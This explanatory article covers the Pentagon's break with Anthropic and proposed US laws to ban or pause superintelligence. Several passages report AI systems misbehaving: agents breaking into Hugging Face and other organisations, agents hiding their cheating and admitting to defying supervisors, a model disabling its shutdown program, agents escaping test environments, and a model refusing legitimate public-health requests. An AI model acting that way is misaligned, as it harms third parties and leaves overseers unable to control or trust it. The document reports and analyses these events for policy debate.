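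For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can still use it. On 18 November, the Trump administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

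### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and agreed to allow all lawful uses. According to the extracts it published, the department will not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safeguards and runs the models in the cloud, so the department has no copies it could alter.

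The weapons clause adds little because it mostly repeats rules the department already has to follow. If the department relaxed Directive 3000.09, the contract might loosen too. OpenAI says this would not happen because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The extracts cite the directive by its 2023 date, which supports that reading, but other parts refer to law and policy in general terms. The surveillance clause goes further, though the word "intentionally" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

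Amodei harshly criticised the agreement in an internal memo that leaked in March, dismissing OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not neutral, since his company had just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival. But it is hard to see why the department would have punished Anthropic over its terms and accepted OpenAI's if OpenAI's had been as strict.

### What remains when a limit goes

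The dispute involved limits of different kinds, and removing one does not remove the others.

| Source of the limit | Example | Who can remove it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The ban on unauthorised electronic surveillance | Congress | Prosecution or a lawsuit, if the breach comes to light |
| Pentagon directive | Human judgment over the use of force | The department | Discipline within the department |
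| Contract | Anthropic's two prohibited uses | The parties, by agreement | The supplier can end the contract or sue, if it finds out |
| Training | A model's refusal to help | Whoever can retrain the model | Nothing in law |

For example, an intelligence analyst might ask a model to use phone-location data the agency had bought to identify everyone who attended a protest. A statute might not clearly prohibit this. Anthropic's contract arguably would, if the agency did it on a large scale, but the company could not enforce the ban technically, because it can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude and the monitoring built into the government version can't block anything. Anthropic would probably learn of the breach only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

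A model trained not to help with mass surveillance might refuse an analyst's request for it, even if nobody at the company knows about the request. But the model might also fail to recognise surveillance that the analyst has split into innocent-looking steps, or refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

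If the contract no longer prohibited the analyst's request, the model might still refuse it. If the developer then supplied a version trained to comply, only the law and the agency's internal rules would restrict the request. The content of the law is therefore very important under an "any lawful use" clause.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes it legally risky for a supplier to limit a model through training. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would refuse only illegal orders, so in theory it would allow every lawful use. But the department and the developer might disagree about which orders are illegal. In the opinion, as quoted by ETV Bharat, the majority was concerned with functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". This wording suggests that the department's view would usually prevail.

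### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei, and the maker of a fighter jet doesn't approve its targets. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack could not sensibly depend on such a call. A Lawfare article that criticised the designation still accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability.

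The argument is weaker as a defence of what the department did to Anthropic. Amodei had accepted that the department makes military decisions, and the department could have bought from another supplier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, it had little reason to refuse the two limits, unless it feared disputes over what they meant.

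Michael later described a much wider disagreement than the two refusals in Lin's order. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic would not let the military use its software for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. A ban on all weapons development would be a serious problem for the department, whereas a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would leave most of its work unaffected.

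Anthropic's better argument is that the law has gaps, so a promise to act lawfully does not rule out everything people fear. The government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a person's long-term location history, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. A bill to stop this passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but not the Senate. Agencies once had too few analysts to study everyone, but AI could combine the location records, purchases and social media posts of millions of people into individual profiles. Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal is therefore true of only some kinds.

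The main rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is a directive, so the department that wants to use the weapons also interprets the rule, grants exceptions and can rewrite it. Courts are unlikely to step in, because people affected by a secret military system would often struggle to show that it had affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their communications.

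A supplier's refusal is a poor way to fill these gaps, because a company can drop its limits under commercial pressure or lose the contract to a rival with looser ones, as Anthropic did. Many people in the industry and the military still thought the government had gone too far. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

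Congress could require a warrant for bought location data and make the human-judgment rule a statute. The department could not then avoid those limits by changing suppliers or rewriting a directive.

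## Would any proposed law ban or halt superintelligence?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors in both parties and would let the commerce secretary halt a particular project in an emergency. Neither had passed by early December 2026, and Congress has never limited how capable an AI system may be. Democrats won both chambers in November, but without enough seats to override a veto by President Trump.

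### What the ban would cover

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. The bill counts a system as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, or if it could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

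The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first proposed a lower threshold. In their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which would have covered AGI as well. The later wording still doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with. Some researchers would say that models on sale in 2026 already meet the standard if it is an average adult, but far fewer would say so if it is the leading expert in each field.

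The second definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of them, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Six appear in the accounts by Reason, Roll Call and the law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026):

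- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting into secured digital or physical systems without authorisation
- continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Crowell & Moring treats some of these as part of the definition of superintelligence, but they are separate from it in the passages Reason quotes. A developer would be breaking the law under either reading.

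The ban covers systems that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI largely do not cover. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this would force the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it, so a manager who let a test continue after repeated warnings might be guilty without intending harm. The same manager would probably not be guilty under the federal hacking law, which requires intent.

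#### The pause and the new department

The bill would also stop work on "advanced" AI systems, which its official summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. This is the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of California's threshold. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover far more than 2026's frontier systems. Casar has said the pause would not stop all AI.

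The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, Roll Call reports. This is much closer to how the government approves medicines than to any state AI law, because state officials receive paperwork but cannot reject a model.

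The pause would end once the new department was "fully staffed," which is an odd condition. The department would have to compete with AI companies for specialists, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. A president who opposed the department could leave many of its jobs unfilled, but that would prolong the pause, which the president would presumably oppose even more. A Congress that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to fund the department.

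The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removing a capability is difficult. A model trained to refuse hacking requests often retains the ability to hack, and users have repeatedly found ways around such refusals.

### Do current models already break the ban?

Current models clearly have at least one of the six characteristics. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and four other publicly available services, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Anthropic's models breached three organisations. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The bill covers internal deployment, so the version in OpenAI's test would have broken the ban even if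 the product sold with safeguards is a different system, as OpenAI could argue.

Deception is nearly as easy to show. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and admitted to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The word "deceive" may also cover much weaker systems, since any chatbot that can write a convincing scam email can deceive to some degree.

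The evidence on AI research is more ambiguous. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for more than half of the difference, so without it the pace would have been below 1.5:

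2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33

On these figures, AI increased the pace of progress by at least a third and at most doubled it. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Reason argues that the court wouldn't need to, because the bill also covers a capacity to "automate" the process. But a defendant could reply that automating the process means doing all of it, and well-specified tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which problem to work on.

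The evidence on the other three is patchier. In a press release, reposted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors claim that AI models can create "never-before-seen viruses". Researchers used AI to design working viruses in 2025, but those infect bacteria rather than people. In tests that year, an OpenAI model sometimes disabled a program meant to shut it down. Whether an agent that rewrites its own instructions has modified its "functions" depends on what that word means.

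Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, concludes that the bill would outlaw the models that frontier developers are building now. The sponsors' press release supports this reading, and the breadth may be deliberate. The sponsors claim in it that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and Casar promises to "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to replace humans in developing new AI.

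But a ban this broad would force companies to withdraw or retrain existing models, including ones that hospitals and banks rely on. A security firm's tool for testing a client's network can usually break into other networks too, so possessing it could be a crime. Almost every frontier developer would be in breach, so the government could choose whom to prosecute, and an administration that cut Anthropic off for refusing two contract terms might use that power.

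Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is vague. Computing power and better chips could lead to superintelligence too, although neither is a characteristic of a system.

The sponsors need a precursor to regulate, because a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late. Enriched uranium works well as a precursor in nuclear law because inspectors can weigh it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a set score on a defined test, such as the share of research tasks that a model completes without help. A regulator could update the test as models changed. But a model's score depends on its tools and on how testers question it, and a developer facing a ban would have a strong incentive to keep the score low.

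Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. He said on a podcast in November that it might win some Republican support. The new bill would need to define the term. His first bill uses it once and never explains it, as Reason points out. Engineers at every frontier company already use AI to write code for the next model, so legislators would have to decide how much of that work a person must still do.

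### An emergency order from the commerce secretary

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would require developers to report AI incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing the safety of their models.

The proposed law wouldn't ban superintelligence, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No federal official currently has a power like this.

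The word "imminent" would limit the power considerably. An agent that had escaped and was attacking a power grid would qualify. A model that was gradually taking over its developer's research probably would not, because no disaster would be close, even though many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive this way. The secretary would also depend on companies for information. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until it was over, so an order could only have prevented another one.

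The commerce secretary answers to President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax. The secretary might never issue an order, or might issue one against a company the president dislikes.

#### The November rewrite

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, the bill's Democratic co-author, began rewriting it after the elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, and preempt only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

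If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, Trahan's version would replace California's 15-day deadline but let New York and Illinois keep their 72-hour deadlines. A state could also still pass the ban on risky releases that New York dropped. The main objection is likely to be that developers who want one set of rules for the whole country would not get it. But a bill that displaced stricter state laws would face difficulties too. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

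The new duties on recursive self-improvement may matter more than the emergency power, because an auditor could examine how much of a company's research its models were doing, and whether anyone was checking that work, long before there was a product to regulate.

### Kill switches, compulsory tests and lawsuits

Other proposals would each do part of this. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to push in the new Congress, would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This would help with an agent running in its developer's own data centre, but would do little about one that had copied itself onto other people's servers or about a model whose weights anyone can download.

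Representative Ro Khanna, also of California, co-sponsored the Sanders bill and plans one of his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government had guardrails in place. It would also criminalise deploying AI that destroys civilian populations, and punish AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Khanna will need to write that last offence carefully, because if it covered switching off safeguards for a test, as OpenAI did, everyone would know less about what models can do.

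The oldest of these bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a compulsory testing programme for the most powerful models. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the fine for not complying is at least $1 million a day. That is at least $365 million a year, a thousand times what New York charges a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement.

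The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a summary by the bill tracker Congress Docket, it defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, perform at superhuman levels across domains and potentially modify itself to get around human control. An AI that surpassed every scientist but could not modify itself might count as superintelligence under the Sanders bill but not under this one.

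| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Could officials stop a superintelligence project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | No superintelligence or precursors; a pause above 10^25 operations | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced June 2026; Trahan is rewriting it | Incident reports, audits, safety assessments | Yes, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
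| AI Kill Switch Act | On Lieu's agenda for the new Congress | A working way to shut systems down | Only after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until guardrails exist | Yes, if the project relies on self-improvement |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | Federal testing above 10^26 operations | Officials could fine a developer that refused testing |

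Two more bills, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Either could help a company in Hugging Face's position, which would struggle to prove intent under the federal hacking law.

Sanders has also proposed an indirect limit. His March 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Developers could keep training models in existing data centres.

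The British MP Alex Sobel has also proposed a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the US and British bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Is a ban a good idea?

The idea of banning superintelligence by law became prominent in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. A draft of the data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those behind it. The Sanders ban is stricter because it is permanent. Scientific consensus would not lift it, though a later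 Congress could repeal it.

The basic argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and a failure might be impossible to reverse. Some people who build AI agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Stuart Russell compares the companies' plans to Russian roulette (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

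The heads of the companies mostly want rules rather than a ban. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic included a plan for China in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* divides the plan into two parts. The first part would slow Chinese developers by restricting chip exports, tightening security at American companies and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. The second would offer China a deal to ban certain dangerous uses, test models before release and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

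A speed limit would let developers continue, which suits a company that builds frontier models. It might also be easier to agree on than a ban. But someone would have to measure the speed, and the METR estimate shows that such measurements are still rough.

#### If China doesn't stop

The most common objection to a ban is that Chinese developers would keep going if American developers stopped. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement.

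Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do the same for AI. The comparison supports a joint limit better than it supports his bill. Under the 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed their missiles over the same period and inspected each other's bases. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls, but its pause would begin at once, whatever China did.

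How much this matters depends on the length of the pause and on China's access to chips. American developers might keep their lead if they stopped for six months while strict export controls held back Chinese developers. A pause of several years would be much riskier. If a superintelligence would escape its makers' control wherever it was built, the country that built it first would not benefit.

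#### Checking that everyone complies

Training runs are harder to count than missiles. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre from its electricity use, but someone would also have to check what its chips were doing, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. Khanna wants the United States and China to agree on "basic inspections", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, has called for a deal that both sides can enforce and verify.

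Verification is difficult even within one country. Developers count their own computation, and better methods achieve the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. A developer may also discover a precursor only after training a model that has it. Nat Purser, whose organisation favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. Her point supports stopping soon, but it also means inspectors might miss a breach.

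#### What a ban would cost

A permanent ban would also give up whatever good a superintelligence might do, unless Congress changed its mind, and even a pause would postpone those benefits. Casar himself is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. A system that outperformed every scientist might cure diseases decades sooner and save people who would otherwise die in the meantime. The 2025 statement deals with this objection better than the Sanders bill because its prohibition ends when scientists and the public are satisfied.

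Narrow programs such as AlphaFold could provide some of the same benefits without superintelligence, though nobody knows how many. The precursor list, if read broadly, could also cover some scientific tools, since a model that designs proteins well for medicine may also help design a toxin.

Steinhauser praised Sanders and Casar in September for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Less than two months later, his group joined the lawsuit asking a California judge to freeze frontier development.

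### A Democratic Congress and Trump's veto

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. AI as an election issue helped them win. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Many voters were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence, but an AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

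Every pending bill lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If everyone voted, that would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat was in favour.

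The Sanders ban is very unlikely to pass Congress or get Trump's signature. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that its sponsors hoped Democrats would make it a top priority after the elections, but many Democrats prefer safety standards, outside evaluations and incident reports. Trump told the United Nations that he would "encourage" superintelligence rather than rein it in. He was using the term in his own sense, but he is still very unlikely to sign a law that would pause most frontier development.

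Incident reporting and audits have better prospects. Before the elections, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November, representatives from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Trump has said he wants moderate safety rules, and the companies that signed the Accord have said it may make sense to put its steps into law.

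Democrats disagree about how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lawmakers have not settled whether a federal law should override state laws.

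Pressure on them increased that week. Sanders told the Senate that Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign will cost at least $1 million and is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. After the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 3 December, the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, argued that his conduct showed why companies could not police themselves.

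Congress may regulate chips before it regulates models. In early December, lawmakers from both parties were trying to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Those rules would slow Chinese developers but not American ones. Sponsors of incident reporting or an emergency power could also add their proposals to the defence bill in 2027, because Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. Democrats will also control the committees from January, so they can subpoena the companies' incident records without Trump's approval.
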